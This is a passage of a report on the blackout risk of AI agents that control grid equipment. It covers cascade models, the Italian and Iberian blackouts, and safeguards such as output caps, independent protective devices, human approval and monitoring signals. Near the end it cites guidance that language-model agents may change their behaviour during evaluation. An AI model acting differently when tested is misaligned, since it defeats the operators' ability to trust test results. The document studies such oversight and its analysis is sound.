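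An assessor could wait decades for a large blackout to show the change, but can detect it much sooner from medium-sized cascades. With the same two values of λ, the share of cascades that reach ten failures rises from 2.3 to 9.5 percent, so the assessor would expect about 19 such cascades among 200 on stressed evenings, instead of 4 or 5. Carreras and colleagues also suggest tracking the starting outages and their average propagation, because neither has a heavy tail and a large utility can estimate the propagation from a year of data. For control agents, the assessor can compare these figures before and after each new fleet or major software version, and discard the old tail estimate if they differ.

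## Counting losses in other essential services

The harm from a blackout depends partly on how long it lasts and which other services fail with it, and a count of lost megawatts includes neither. When a 1,000-megawatt blackout lasts 20 minutes, a few people get stuck in lifts and some shops lose sales. After four days, taps run dry, phones stop working and hospitals start moving patients. Even a good estimate of how likely the largest losses in megawatts are can therefore understate the harm.

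Water companies need electricity for their pumps, phone companies for their masts, railways for trains and signals, and banks for card terminals and cash machines. Hospitals need it for almost everything. Restoring power also depends on other services. Repair crews talk to the control room by phone or radio, fuel arrives by road, and many power plants need cooling water. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, found that in the large blackouts of 2003, trivial events, such as a branch touching a line, combined with other problems and paralysed entire sectors of the economy.

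### How losses grow as backups run out

Batteries, tanks and generators keep most essential services running during a short outage, so the hourly loss rises as each backup runs out. The figures below are invented examples for a city of a million people.

| Service | Backup lasts | Loss per hour once it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Homes and shops | No backup | $1 million |
| Mobile phones and card payments | 6 hours | $2 million |
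| Water | 24 hours | $4 million |
| Hospitals | 72 hours | $8 million |

A four-hour blackout costs this city $4 million, a one-day blackout $60 million, and a one-week blackout about $1.8 billion. The one-week blackout lasts seven times as long as the one-day blackout but costs about 31 times as much.

Real losses won't follow such neat steps. They may grow more slowly after a few days, once people have left and the army has brought in water, or they may grow faster because backups can depend on one another. A hospital generator needs fuel, the fuel depot needs power for its pumps, and the delivery driver may need a working phone to find out where to go. If phones fail after six hours and crews need twelve to restore the grid, the repairs slow down and more backups run out.

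A second blackout can do more harm than the first if it comes before batteries have recharged and tanks have refilled. A fleet of control agents with a faulty setting may cause such a blackout by repeating its error as soon as the grid is running again. An assessor who simulates blackouts should therefore record how long each area stays without power and whether it loses power twice.

### A model of two networks that need each other

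In 2010, Buldyrev and colleagues proposed a model that made many researchers worry about this kind of mutual dependence. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review that Buldyrev co-wrote, explains the model.

The model has two networks of equal size, for example power stations and the servers that control them. Each station has one server as its partner, and neither works without the other. A random share of the stations fails first, and their servers stop. This cuts other servers off from the largest connected group, and the model assumes that anything outside that group stops working. The partner stations of those servers then stop too, which breaks up the power network further. The failures pass between the two networks until they stop spreading or nothing is left.

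Suppose the links within each network are random and each node has k links on average. A single network keeps a large connected group if more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial failure. For the coupled pair, the threshold is about 2.4554/k.

| Average links per node (k) | Initial failures that destroy a single network | Initial failures that destroy the coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 60% | 1.8% |
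| 3 | 67% | 18% |
| 4 | 75% | 39% |
| 6 | 83% | 59% |

The coupled pair also collapses abruptly. The working part of a single network shrinks smoothly to nothing as initial failures increase. In a coupled pair with four links per node, about 31 percent of the nodes still work just before the threshold, and almost none do just after it. In simulations with 128,000 nodes close to the threshold, failures slowed to very few per round for many rounds before the whole system suddenly collapsed. If real systems behaved like this, a slowdown in failures would be poor evidence that a cascade was over.

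Backups make a collapse harder to trigger and can make it gradual. Havlin and colleagues describe cases in which only some nodes need a partner, for instance because the other servers have emergency power. With 2.5 links per node, if 70 percent of the nodes in one network and 60 percent in the other need a partner, the collapse is still abrupt, but it takes an initial failure of about 25 percent, compared with 1.8 percent when every node needs one. If the shares are 20 and 75 percent, the decline is gradual.

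### What happened in Italy in 2003

The standard illustration of the model is the blackout that hit nearly all of Italy on 28 September 2003. A well-known series of maps shows failures spreading between power stations and internet servers. Havlin and colleagues call the maps a "cartoon" of a typical cascade in the model, which assumes that each server depends on the nearest power station. Later papers presented the modelled cascade as what actually happened. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013), for example, states that the blackout resulted from such interdependency.

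The official report gives a different account. UCTE, then the association of European grid operators, published it as *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 03:01 | A Swiss line carrying power towards Italy touched a tree and tripped; attempts to reconnect it failed |
| 03:11 | The Swiss control centre phoned Rome and asked Italy to import 300 MW less |
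| 03:21 | Italy had made the reduction, but a second Swiss line was still overloaded |
| 03:25 | The second line sagged into a tree and tripped |
| 12 seconds later | The remaining lines had tripped and Italy was on its own |
| 2 minutes 30 seconds after that | Frequency reached 47.5 hertz and the Italian grid collapsed |

The report lists four main reasons for the blackout. A protective device blocked the reconnection of the first line. The operators didn't know that the second line could withstand its overload for only about 15 minutes, and they asked for too little help. The Italian grid became unstable as it separated. The last reason was the practice for cutting trees near lines. None of the four was a communication network losing power. The operators' phone call went through, but they asked for only 300 megawatts, when Italy's storage plants were using about 3,500 megawatts to pump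 water uphill and could have stopped. Johnson, who studied the human and managerial causes, suggests that operators arguably relied too much on computer-based decision support. That lesson may be more useful than the maps to someone assessing control agents.

Communications could still have affected the restoration, which took until about 08:00 in most of the north and 21:40 in Sicily. But UCTE says the restoration might have been quicker if more power plants had kept themselves running or started without outside power. So the blackout is weak evidence for the model it inspired. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* itself found that Italy's real network was robust to total failure, although parts of it were very vulnerable.

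### When connections help

Links in Buldyrev's model do nothing except pass on failures, so adding more can only make things worse, whereas real connections exist because they are useful.

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) describes one useful function of links between networks, which is to let each network pass excess load to the other. The paper uses a version of the sandpile model in which grains represent load. Grains land on random nodes, and a node with more grains than it can hold sends one to each neighbour, which may then overflow too.

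Adding links between two networks helps at first. In simulations, raising the share of nodes with an outside link from 0.05 percent to 7.5 percent made a cascade through more than half of one network 70 percent less likely. Beyond that point, the chance rose again because the other network sent more load back and because the extra links let both networks hold more load in total. Small cascades became more common at the share of links that made large ones least likely. The largest cascades across the two networks combined also grew, even while the added links were making each network safer.

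The 7.5 percent figure comes from random networks with three internal links per node and is not a target for a real grid. The study also used two real grids in the south-eastern United States, which had 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, modelled power flows instead of sand. They simulated the Polish grid, which has 2,383 nodes, alongside a communication network that carries measurements to a control centre. Each simulated minute, the centre calculates the smallest cuts in generation and demand that would relieve overloaded lines. They varied the share of grid nodes with a communication link and ran 1,000 cases for each setting, disabling a random 5 percent of the nodes in each case.

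| Version | When a site loses power | When its communications fail | Effect of more links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communications keep working on batteries | Does not occur | Less risk |
| Non-ideal | Communications may fail, with a chance equal to the share of local demand cut | The centre can no longer control the site | Less risk |
| Vulnerable | As in the non-ideal version | Generation and demand at the site shut down at once | More risk |

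The safest grid had a link at every node in the first two versions but no links in the third, as in Buldyrev's model. Korkali and colleagues consider the third version unrealistic because engineers design control systems to avoid the dependence it assumes.

These models therefore disagree because they make different assumptions about what a link does and what happens when it breaks. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, makes the same point about power stations and their control units. More coupling makes the grid more robust if a station keeps running when its control unit fails, but weaker if the station stops. The number of alternative suppliers also matters. In *Cascade of failures in coupled network systems with multiple support-dependent relations* (2010), a communication station keeps working as long as at least one of several power stations supplies it.

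An assessor can apply this to control agents by asking what a battery does when it loses contact with its software. The connection is closer to the first two Polish versions if the battery keeps to a safe output, and closer to the third if the battery disconnects.

Even the favourable Polish results assume a control centre that never makes a mistake. An agent could use the same links to cut the wrong power plant, but none of the three versions includes this possibility. The simulation also holds voltage at its normal level, so it could not have reproduced the cascade in Spain and Portugal.

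### How often failures cross between sectors

Past incidents can show which of these dependences matter in practice. *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) looks for patterns in Europe using a database of more than 4,500 serious disruptions around the world, compiled from news reports up to June 2009. Fewer sectors caused cascades than many models suggest, and the reports hardly ever described two sectors that depended on each other. The team had reached much the same conclusion a year earlier, when the database held about half as many incidents.

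*The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011), a later analysis of news reports, found that cascades between sectors are not rare. But they followed a few paths around energy and telecommunications, mostly in one direction, and most stopped quickly.

This is evidence against using Buldyrev's model for everyday incidents, because its abrupt collapse requires failures to travel both ways. It is weaker evidence about the worst cases. Reporters will write that a blackout stopped the trains, but they may never learn that a dead phone network delayed the repair crew. Two-way effects also require an outage long enough to drain backups, and a few thousand mostly ordinary incidents may include very few outages that long.

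Starting with big blackouts is a better way to learn what follows them. *Empirical Framework for Characterizing Infrastructure Failure Interdependencies* traces which other services failed in the North American blackout of August 2003, the Quebec ice storm of 1998 and three Florida hurricanes in 2004. The storms also damaged other services directly, so the loss of power caused only part of the harm in those cases.

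More recently, Luiijf and Klaver (2021) returned to the subject with an empirical data set in *Analysis and lessons identified on critical infrastructures and dependencies*. Bahmani's *How hazard-related disruptions become system-wide crises* (2026) reviews events from 1980 to 2025 and still describes the comparative evidence as fragmented.

The news data also end in 2009, before AI agents were widely used, so they don't cover the failure paths through shared models that Thapa and colleagues describe. If a power company and a water company buy agents built on the same model, a bad update could disrupt both on the same day, and the water company's backup generators would not fix its agents.

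### The inoperability method

An assessor who wants a number for several sectors at once can use the inoperability input-output method. It adapts a standard economic technique for working out how much each industry needs from the others. A sector's inoperability, q, is the share of its normal service that it can't deliver, from 0 to 1. For each sector,

inoperability = direct damage + the effects of the other sectors' inoperability

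Take power and water. Suppose a complete loss of power would stop half of the water supply, and a complete loss of water would stop 20 percent of power generation because some plants need it for cooling. A cascade then takes out 30 percent of the power supply and does no direct damage to water. The equations are

q(power) = 0.3 + 0.2 × q(water)

q(water) = 0.5 × q(power)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives q(power) = 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 and q(water) = 0.17. The loop adds about three percentage points to the power loss and cuts the water supply by a sixth. If power normally earns $12 million a day in this region and water $3 million, the daily loss is $4 million for power and $0.5 million for water.

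The arithmetic is the same as for an interaction matrix, but with shares of lost service instead of counts of failures. It extends easily to 50 sectors, but the coefficients are hard to find. Analysts often take them from national accounts, which record how much money sectors pay one another. These payments can understate how much one sector depends on another. A water company may spend only a small part of its budget on electricity and still be unable to pump water without it.

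The equations are also linear, so halving an outage always halves the estimated harm. The real relationship is much more uneven when a water tower keeps up the supply for a day and then suddenly runs dry. Dynamic versions of the method let each sector's inoperability change over time. *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) also gives each infrastructure several possible states, using power and water networks as its example. Even so, a regional average can hide a town that has lost all its water while the rest of the region has lost none. Counting water at its sales price also misses most of the harm to people who have nothing to drink.

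The method is good enough for a first estimate of which sectors to study in detail. For long blackouts, a list of backup times like the one for the imaginary city is probably more informative.

### What $100 billion of damage would take

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, estimates that an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage. That is roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

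The scenario concerns deliberate attacks, not accidents. GovAI examined how attackers could cause such a blackout, either by physically damaging critical equipment or by starting a cascade and then keeping the power off. It found no single technical obstacle. The main limit seems to be the organisation needed to combine many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage look considerably easier.

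A *common-cause error* can affect hundreds of agents without anyone coordinating it. But nobody would be working to keep the power off afterwards, so an accidental blackout would be much less likely than a deliberate one to last a week, unless it destroyed equipment that is hard to replace or the agents kept repeating their error.

Accidental blackouts have also come much closer to this scale than cyberattacks have. The scenario involves 700 million person-days without power. The Italian blackout affected about 56 million people, and if they lost power for half a day on average, that was 28 million person-days, one twenty-fifth as many. The scenario's damage is about $140 per person-day. At that rate, the Italian blackout would have cost about $4 billion. The true figure was probably lower because the blackout began in the middle of a Saturday night and ended before many backups ran out.

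### Losses that fall on other people

The company that runs a fleet of agents would bear only part of such a loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion blackout from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. The safeguard saves society an average of $10 million a year, so it is worth buying. But if the company would bear only 5 percent of the loss, the safeguard saves it an average of $500,000 a year, so it will not buy the safeguard if it considers only its own finances.

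The gap between a company's losses and society's is widest in the worst blackouts. A company worth $300 million can't lose much more than that, whether the blackout costs society $1 billion or $100 billion. If it calculates a *tail average* from its own losses, the result will barely change when the worst blackouts become ten times worse. Fines, reliability rules and the fear of a ruined reputation all give the company more reason to prevent these blackouts, and insurance can too if the premium reflects the risk.

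In the sandpile model, a grid owner who wants to avoid large cascades at home would add links up to the number that best protects that grid, which would make the largest cascades across all the grids bigger. If the grids differ, only one of them can have the number of links that is best for it. Brummitt and colleagues also found that networks with more capacity send larger cascades into those with less, and they think this could start an arms race for capacity.

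Many experts have called for more regulation because they worry about underinvestment. Van Eeten and colleagues disagree, because they found few paths between sectors and most cascades stopped quickly. Their argument is reasonable for ordinary incidents but weaker for rare disasters, because the few cascades that don't stop quickly can still cause most of the damage. An assessor should therefore estimate both the operator's own loss and the loss to everyone affected, and report the difference.

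## Limiting how far failures spread

Stopping failures from spreading usually does more to prevent very large blackouts than making errors rarer. Suppose a group of agents makes 100 errors a year on stressed evenings, when λ is 0.9.

| | Failures a year | Cascades of 100 or more failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9, 100 starting errors | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| λ = 0.9, 50 starting errors | 500 | 0.85 |
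| λ = 0.8, 100 starting errors | 500 | 0.14 |

Either halving the errors or lowering λ to 0.8 halves the yearly number of failures. But lowering λ makes large cascades about twelve times rarer, while halving the errors makes them only twice as rare. An operator who compares safeguards by average losses would miss this difference.

Lowering λ helps little when it is already low, so these measures matter most when the grid is close to its limits. It also does little against a *common-cause error* that makes hundreds of agents fail at the start. To guard against such an error, the operator has to limit how many agents can fail together or how much each can do.

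The evidence for the measures below comes from conventional equipment, simulations and argument. Nobody appears to have published a trial of any of these measures with AI agents controlling a live grid.

### Limits on the size and speed of each action

An operator can limit how much an agent may adjust equipment in one decision. If a 100-megawatt battery may change its output by only 10 megawatts every five minutes, one wrong decision cannot take it from full discharge to full charge. In RAND's simulated grid, a similar restriction stopped the drift towards the worse state but also reduced performance.

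Some Spanish power plants had no limit on how quickly they could change their output before the 2025 blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) compares the speed of these changes to that of switching events, in which equipment connects or disconnects instantly. The panel wants tighter connection requirements or controller settings to smooth the changes.

Capping how fast a battery can change its output limits its ability to replace a lost power plant within a second, which is part of its value. One compromise is to allow fast changes only when they bring frequency back toward normal, according to a meter that the agent doesn't control. The fleet needs its own cap as well, because 500 batteries that may each move 0.2 megawatts a minute can together complete a 2,000-megawatt swing in 20 minutes. Caps also slow down corrections. If an agent limited to 10 megawatts per decision has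 drifted 40 megawatts from the right output, it needs four more decisions to return.

### Protective devices the agent cannot change

A separate device can block an agent's command or disconnect the equipment it controls. The device needs its own sensor and settings that the agent can't change, or one false reading or bad update could make both the agent and the device fail. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that covers non-AI safety functions of this kind for AI-controlled equipment, but they give no trial results.

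Making devices independent isn't enough to contain a failure if many of them react to the same disturbance. On 18 May 2025, three weeks after the Iberian blackout, North Macedonia also lost power. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the North Macedonian blackout to operating the grid above its voltage limit of 420 kilovolts, after which every transformer between the 400-kilovolt and 110-kilovolt networks tripped. Relays that disconnect transformers to protect them can therefore help bring down the grid. According to the German think tank Agora Energiewende, the way equipment disconnects under stress often determines how large an event becomes.

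### How the Iberian recommendations change the response

In Spain, each lost plant raised the voltage and so pushed other plants towards disconnecting. The panel's recommendations weaken this loop at several points.

Plants would respond to voltage instead of keeping a fixed ratio between real and reactive power. A plant in voltage-control mode absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises, until its inverters reach their limit. In the coupling table, its effect on voltage changes from harmful to helpful.

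Spain would also keep its 400-kilovolt grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts, as the rest of Europe does. Plants that must stay connected up to 435 kilovolts would then have a 15-kilovolt margin instead of almost none. Grid operators would check that relays are set according to the rules and do not trip during brief voltage spikes. Small solar panels would have to stay connected when voltage is high. Automatic controls would switch the shunt reactors, which operators had switched too slowly by hand.

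Some popular remedies would not have worked. UKERC quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of the European grid. The automatic cuts in demand worked as designed, but they were meant to respond to falling frequency. Power Magazine reports that such cuts often disconnect rooftop solar along with customers, and that the panel suggests exempting local circuits that are sending power back to the grid.

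Most of this needs no new technology. EPRI (2025) notes that Spain had for years required many plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. pv magazine's *Spain enables 50-plus renewable plants for real-time voltage control* (2026) reports that Red Eléctrica started real-time control on 17 March 2026. By mid-February, 365 installations had applied, 155 had gone through technical tests and 74 had qualified, with a capacity of about 6.7 gigawatts. Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables*, reports that 15 gigawatts of renewables had been enabled by the end of October, out of 32.5 gigawatts that could take part.

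El Español's *CNMC modifica procedimientos de operación para incentivar que las renovables participen* (2026) reports the regulator's estimate that the variable cost would be about €145 million a year if some 70 gigawatts of plants of all kinds join. Delay has also been expensive, because Red Eléctrica has relied more on gas plants since the blackout. Economía Digital's *El mecanismo antiapagón de Red Eléctrica le cuesta 120 millones* (2026) puts the cost to wind and solar companies at €120 million. The regulator has since seen less use of gas plants to relieve grid constraints, according to Acosta.

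These figures count the plants that can respond but don't measure how much less readily failures now spread. An operator could estimate that by comparing how far the voltage rises after ordinary trips of plants of the same size before and after the change.

### Random delays

Identical agents that react to the same signal can cause a disturbance even if each reacts sensibly. If 500 batteries of 2 megawatts each start discharging when the price passes a threshold, they add 1,000 megawatts within a second. If each instead waits a random time of up to ten minutes, they add about 100 megawatts a minute, and those still waiting can check whether the grid needs them. The check matters more than the delay, because without it the batteries still add all 1,000 megawatts.

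In *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics*, Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues (2020) tested a related idea on an artificial grid with 400 nodes and 617 lines. Random bursts of demand raised the number of blackouts. Smart devices then postponed the bursts whenever total demand was high and made up for them at random times once demand was low. For bursts averaging up to about 8 percent of a node's demand, this brought the number of blackouts back to roughly its level without bursts, about 0.3 a day, counting any loss above 0.001 percent of demand as a blackout. The largest blackouts became no more common. With bigger bursts, postponing still helped, but it moved many blackouts to the night and early morning.

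This would make customers wait. At the recovery rate listed for the simulation, a postponed task waits an average of 800 five-minute steps with low demand, which add up to almost three days. Some vehicle charging might be able to wait that long, but refrigeration could not.

Random delays can also fail to keep devices from acting together. Carreras and colleagues cite an earlier scheme in which appliances postponed their tasks whenever grid frequency left its normal range. Small and medium swings in frequency became rarer, but large ones became more likely, because many appliances sometimes ran their postponed tasks at the same time despite the random delays. In later work, groups of appliances communicated and took opposite actions, which almost eliminated the large swings but made the appliances depend on a shared message system. Copies of one program will all choose the same "random" delay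 if they start from the same seed number.

### Different models and suppliers

In the earlier example with 500 agents, a shared cause made the whole fleet fail about once in 190 years. Suppose the owner instead buys 100 agents from each of five suppliers, and 20 percent of the shared errors still affect everyone, for instance because all the agents use the same weather forecast. All 500 agents then fail together about once in 950 years. About once in 48 years, all 100 agents from one of the suppliers fail together, which shifts at most 400 megawatts if each agent runs a 2-megawatt battery. The owner has more medium-sized failures but fewer very large ones, which is usually better when large losses make up most of the risk.

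But agents that differ can work against each other. Suppose two neighbouring plants keep adjusting their reactive power until the voltage reaches a target, and one aims for 400 kilovolts while the other aims for 404. The first absorbs more and more reactive power and the second supplies more and more, until at least one reaches its limit. The voltage has hardly changed, but the plants have used up reserves they would need in a disturbance. Engineers can prevent this by coordinating the targets and letting each plant settle slightly off its target. This is harder with learned policies, whose targets may not appear anywhere in the settings.

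Using several suppliers also makes the fleet harder to govern. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can control the whole of a system it runs alone, but not an environment it shares with other organisations' agents, even under agreed rules. A grid operator with five suppliers should therefore agree with them beforehand on a common stop signal, who may use it, and a common log format. The operator also has more to test, because five types of agent make ten pairs whose interactions need checking.

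### Sections that can run alone

Separation can stop a cascade at a border. When Iberia's alternating-current lines to France disconnected, a small area of southern France briefly lost power, and the rest of continental Europe was unaffected. But a section that separates must immediately balance its own supply and demand. If it was importing 20 percent of its power, it has to replace that power or cut off a fifth of its demand within seconds. Italy's grid failed to stabilise after it separated in 2003 and collapsed within minutes.

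*Topological Analysis and Mitigation Strategies for Cascading Failures in Power Grid Networks* (2012) proposes forming such islands around small local power sources, along with planned cuts in demand. These islands are hard to run. During Spain's restoration, several attempts to build up isolated areas failed, and those areas had to wait for power from their neighbours. According to Power Magazine, one cause of instability was renewable generation that operators couldn't control. The panel recommends realistic tests of isolated operation every three years. Each section also needs its own reserves, which costs more than sharing them.

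Splitting the software is cheaper. If the 500 agents form ten equal sections that receive updates a day apart, a faulty update reaches 50 agents first, and engineers have a day to notice the fault before the next section is updated. The delay doesn't help if the fault first appears on a hot evening three weeks later, when every section has the update, so the sections should also be able to return to different earlier versions.

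### A simple controller to fall back on

When an agent's readings fall outside the range it was tested on, a supervisor program can hand control to a simpler controller. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) proposes switching to simpler or more conservative policies in this way, using interrupt signals to override agents, and returning to the last safe state. The chapter presents a research agenda and reports no trial results.

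A simple controller can still be unsafe. Spain's fixed ratio of reactive to real power was a very simple rule, and it made the voltage problem worse. The assessor should test the fallback under the conditions that would trigger it. The handover also must not cause a whole fleet of batteries to drop to zero output at once. It is safer for each battery to hold its current output briefly and then move slowly towards the fallback setting, unless its current output is causing the problem.

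Xing and Lin also worry about the resources that backup systems and checks use, and suggest reducing both when the risk is low or energy is limited. Reducing them when energy is limited is wrong for agents on a grid, because errors spread most easily during a power shortage.

### Approval by a person

Sharma and Pursiainen would require human approval for restoring service and reconfiguring the grid, where mistakes have serious consequences. They would let software act alone where people are too slow, such as when balancing the grid within milliseconds. During routine operation, a person would supervise and could take over. These proposals are based on reasoning, and no experiment compares them.

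Operators can approve only a small share of the agents' decisions. If each of the 500 agents decides every five minutes, together they make 100 decisions a minute. If they refer one in 1,000 to an operator, that is 144 requests a day, or one every ten minutes. But unusual situations tend to occur together. If 100 requests arrive in a single hour, the operator has 36 seconds for each and may approve them all. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that constant alerts can overload operators and that people under stress pay attention to fewer things.

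The software needs a safe default for requests that nobody answers, such as holding the present output. People can also approve agents' operating limits hours or days ahead, when there is time to simulate the consequences.

### Why preventing small blackouts can cause larger ones

All these measures can make large blackouts more frequent. Newman, Carreras and colleagues (2011), in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, simulated a grid that engineers upgrade over many years and found that measures against small blackouts can in some cases have this effect, because small and large blackouts both depend on how much spare capacity the grid has.

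The 2020 simulation by Carreras and colleagues uses the same type of model. Demand grows by about 2 percent a year, and after a blackout, engineers repair the affected lines and raise their capacity by 7 percent. A line upgraded about every three and a half years stays at roughly the same percentage of its capacity. Without upgrades, a line at 70 percent of its capacity reaches 85 percent in ten years. A safeguard that prevents small blackouts also prevents the upgrades that would have followed. When a cascade does start, many more lines are close to their limits, so λ is higher. In the simulation, average stress on the lines was lower when blackouts were more frequent.

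The same could happen with control agents. If they quietly correct every small overload, the owner has less reason to build a new line and may be tempted to run more power through the old ones. This is an inference from the model, and no one has observed it in a real fleet of agents.

The effect does not always occur, even in these models. Some earlier controls tested in the same type of model made the largest blackouts more common, but postponing demand did not, because it moved demand to hours when the grid had spare capacity. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) found that preventive maintenance can suppress large blackouts. The argument also assumes that upgrades mainly follow failures, while real planners use forecasts too. If blackout sizes mostly reflect the sizes of cities, as Nesti and colleagues propose, the trade-off may be weak.

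Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, note that blackout sizes follow a power law in some models, while in others blackouts are either very small or very large. They attribute the difference to conditions such as how much overload a line can tolerate and the order in which overloaded lines fail. If a real grid behaves like the second group of models, a drop in the number of small failures would be a poor guide to the danger of a large one.

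Large blackouts are too rare to reveal the trade-off between small and large failures in time, but spare capacity changes sooner. *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) describes evidence that the risk of cascades rises sharply above a critical loading. An operator can therefore record, for the busiest hours of each year, how many lines carry more than 90 percent of their limit and how much reactive power remains in reserve. If small failures become rarer while spare capacity shrinks, the risk of large blackouts may be rising.

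The operator can also simulate ten years of growth with and without the safeguard, using the company's actual rules for upgrades. The simplest precaution is to log every small failure that an agent prevents and plan upgrades as if those failures had happened.

### What to watch in operation

The operator should estimate λ again after every major software version and at least once a year, separately for ordinary and stressed conditions. If 50 of 100 failures followed from earlier ones, the estimate of λ is 0.5, with a 95 percent range of about 0.36 to 0.64. This result isn't good enough if the agreed limit is 0.6, because the range extends above it. If there are too few failures for a useful estimate, the operator can repeat the insertion tests in a simulator with current grid data.

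Agents that act at the same moment are easier to detect because every action provides data. Suppose each of the 500 agents makes a large change in output in 2 percent of all minutes. If they act independently, about ten will do so in a typical minute, with a variance of 9.8. If the recorded variance is six times as high, the correlation between any two agents is about 0.01, because 1 + 499 × 0.01 is roughly 6. A correlation that small would be hard to notice in a test of two agents. Shared prices and time of day will explain part of the correlation, so the operator should compare hours that are similar in both and investigate any correlation that remains.

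Near misses are useful only if someone acts on them. In autumn 2025, Red Eléctrica noticed new, sudden changes in voltage and warned that, although they were within legal limits, they could disconnect plants or customers. According to pv magazine, the company blamed abrupt changes in renewable plants' schedules and the response time of plants that were already controlling voltage. The regulator, CNMC, approved temporary changes to operating procedures on 20 October. It announced further temporary changes in January (CNMC, 2026), and by July the measures had become indefinite, according to El Español.

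Europe responded more slowly to an earlier warning. Power Magazine reports that the causes of the Iberian blackout were remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe, and that the panel had to strengthen two recommendations from the investigation of that incident. Following the panel's advice is voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone does.

Good records are essential. According to Power Magazine, the panel wants grid operators and power producers to hold joint drills, partly to make sure they can deliver standardised data within 24 hours of a major event. An agent's log should contain the readings, the software version, the decision and the time of the action, and it should be stored where the agent can't alter it.

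The operator should decide in advance which signals reduce an agent's authority, since nobody will have time to negotiate this during a disturbance. The list below is a possible starting point.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The upper end of the range for λ exceeds the agreed limit | Halve the largest permitted change in output |
| Agents move together more than shared inputs explain | Lower the cap for the whole fleet and pause software updates |
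| Two independent sensors disagree | Hold the present output and alert an operator |
| Readings leave the range covered by tests | Hand over to the simple controller |
| A device trips and nobody can explain why | Restrict agents with the same version or settings |
| Logs are missing | Allow recommendations only |

Most of these responses should reach the fleet in stages, because a false alarm that restricts every agent at once would also be a common-cause error. Agents should regain authority more slowly than they lost it, starting with a few agents in one section, because an undiscovered fault may cause the same failure again.

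## Deciding whether an agent may control equipment

No utility can test a control agent long enough to show that it will never help cause a very large blackout. Whoever decides what the agent may do has to combine limited test results with evidence about the design, and then compare the grid with the agent to the grid without it.

### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose an agent makes n decisions in a trial and gets all of them right. If its true error rate is h and its errors are independent, the chance of such a clean trial is (1 − h)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

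n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h) ≈ 3/h

This is the *rule of three*, which in reverse gives the 3/n limit used earlier for insertion tests and shadow operation. The times below are for one agent that makes a decision every five minutes.

| Claim about the error rate | Error-free decisions needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | About a day |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 104 days |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 28.5 years |

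An error during the trial makes the claim harder to support. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 with one error and 6.3 with two, so three million decisions with one error show only that the error rate is below about one in 630,000.

A fleet accumulates decisions much faster than a single agent. If 500 agents each decide once a minute, they make three million decisions in just over four days. But a joint failure hits all of them at the same moment, so the operator has only four days of evidence about joint failures, however large the fleet is. Four days without a joint failure show that such failures happen less often than about once every day and a half. Showing that they happen less than once in 190 years, the figure from the earlier example, would take about 570 years of observation. A simulator can run faster than real time, but it will include only the shared causes of failure that somebody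 thought to add.

The rule also assumes that the trial resembles later service. Suppose the grid is close to its limits for 50 hours a year, and the agent makes 600 of its 105,120 yearly decisions in those hours. A year without errors puts its overall error rate below one in 35,000, but its error rate in the stressed hours, which matter most for cascades, only below one in 200. An updated agent may also behave differently, so the count should start again after an update unless the owner can explain why the old results still apply.

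The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with agencies from four other countries, warns that agents built on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so test results may be misleading. Testing an agent on live data without carrying out its commands helps only if the agent can't tell that they are being ignored.

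### What design evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated how much confidence a long record without failures justifies. They found that someone who initially considers every failure rate equally likely, and then sees a system run for a year without failing, should give it only an even chance of getting through another year. The chance of k further years without failure is 1/(1 + k), so the chance of 190 is one in 191.

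Anyone much more confident than this must be relying on other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered the usual kinds, including good engineering practice, the modelling of backup systems, and improvement during testing. They concluded that combining such evidence raises the reliability that people can demonstrate, but not enough for the most demanding uses. Their argument concerned conventional software. Design evidence is probably even harder to apply to a learned policy, because engineers can't read its rules and compare them with a specification.

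If safety depends on a failure rate that nobody can measure, the solution is usually to change the design so that it no longer does. Suppose an agent errs once in 10,000 decisions, and a separate limiter fails to block a bad command once in 1,000 attempts. If the two fail independently, a bad command gets through once in ten million decisions. By the rule of three, confirming the two separate rates takes 30,000 agent decisions without an error and 3,000 limiter tests without a failure, which is a few months' work.

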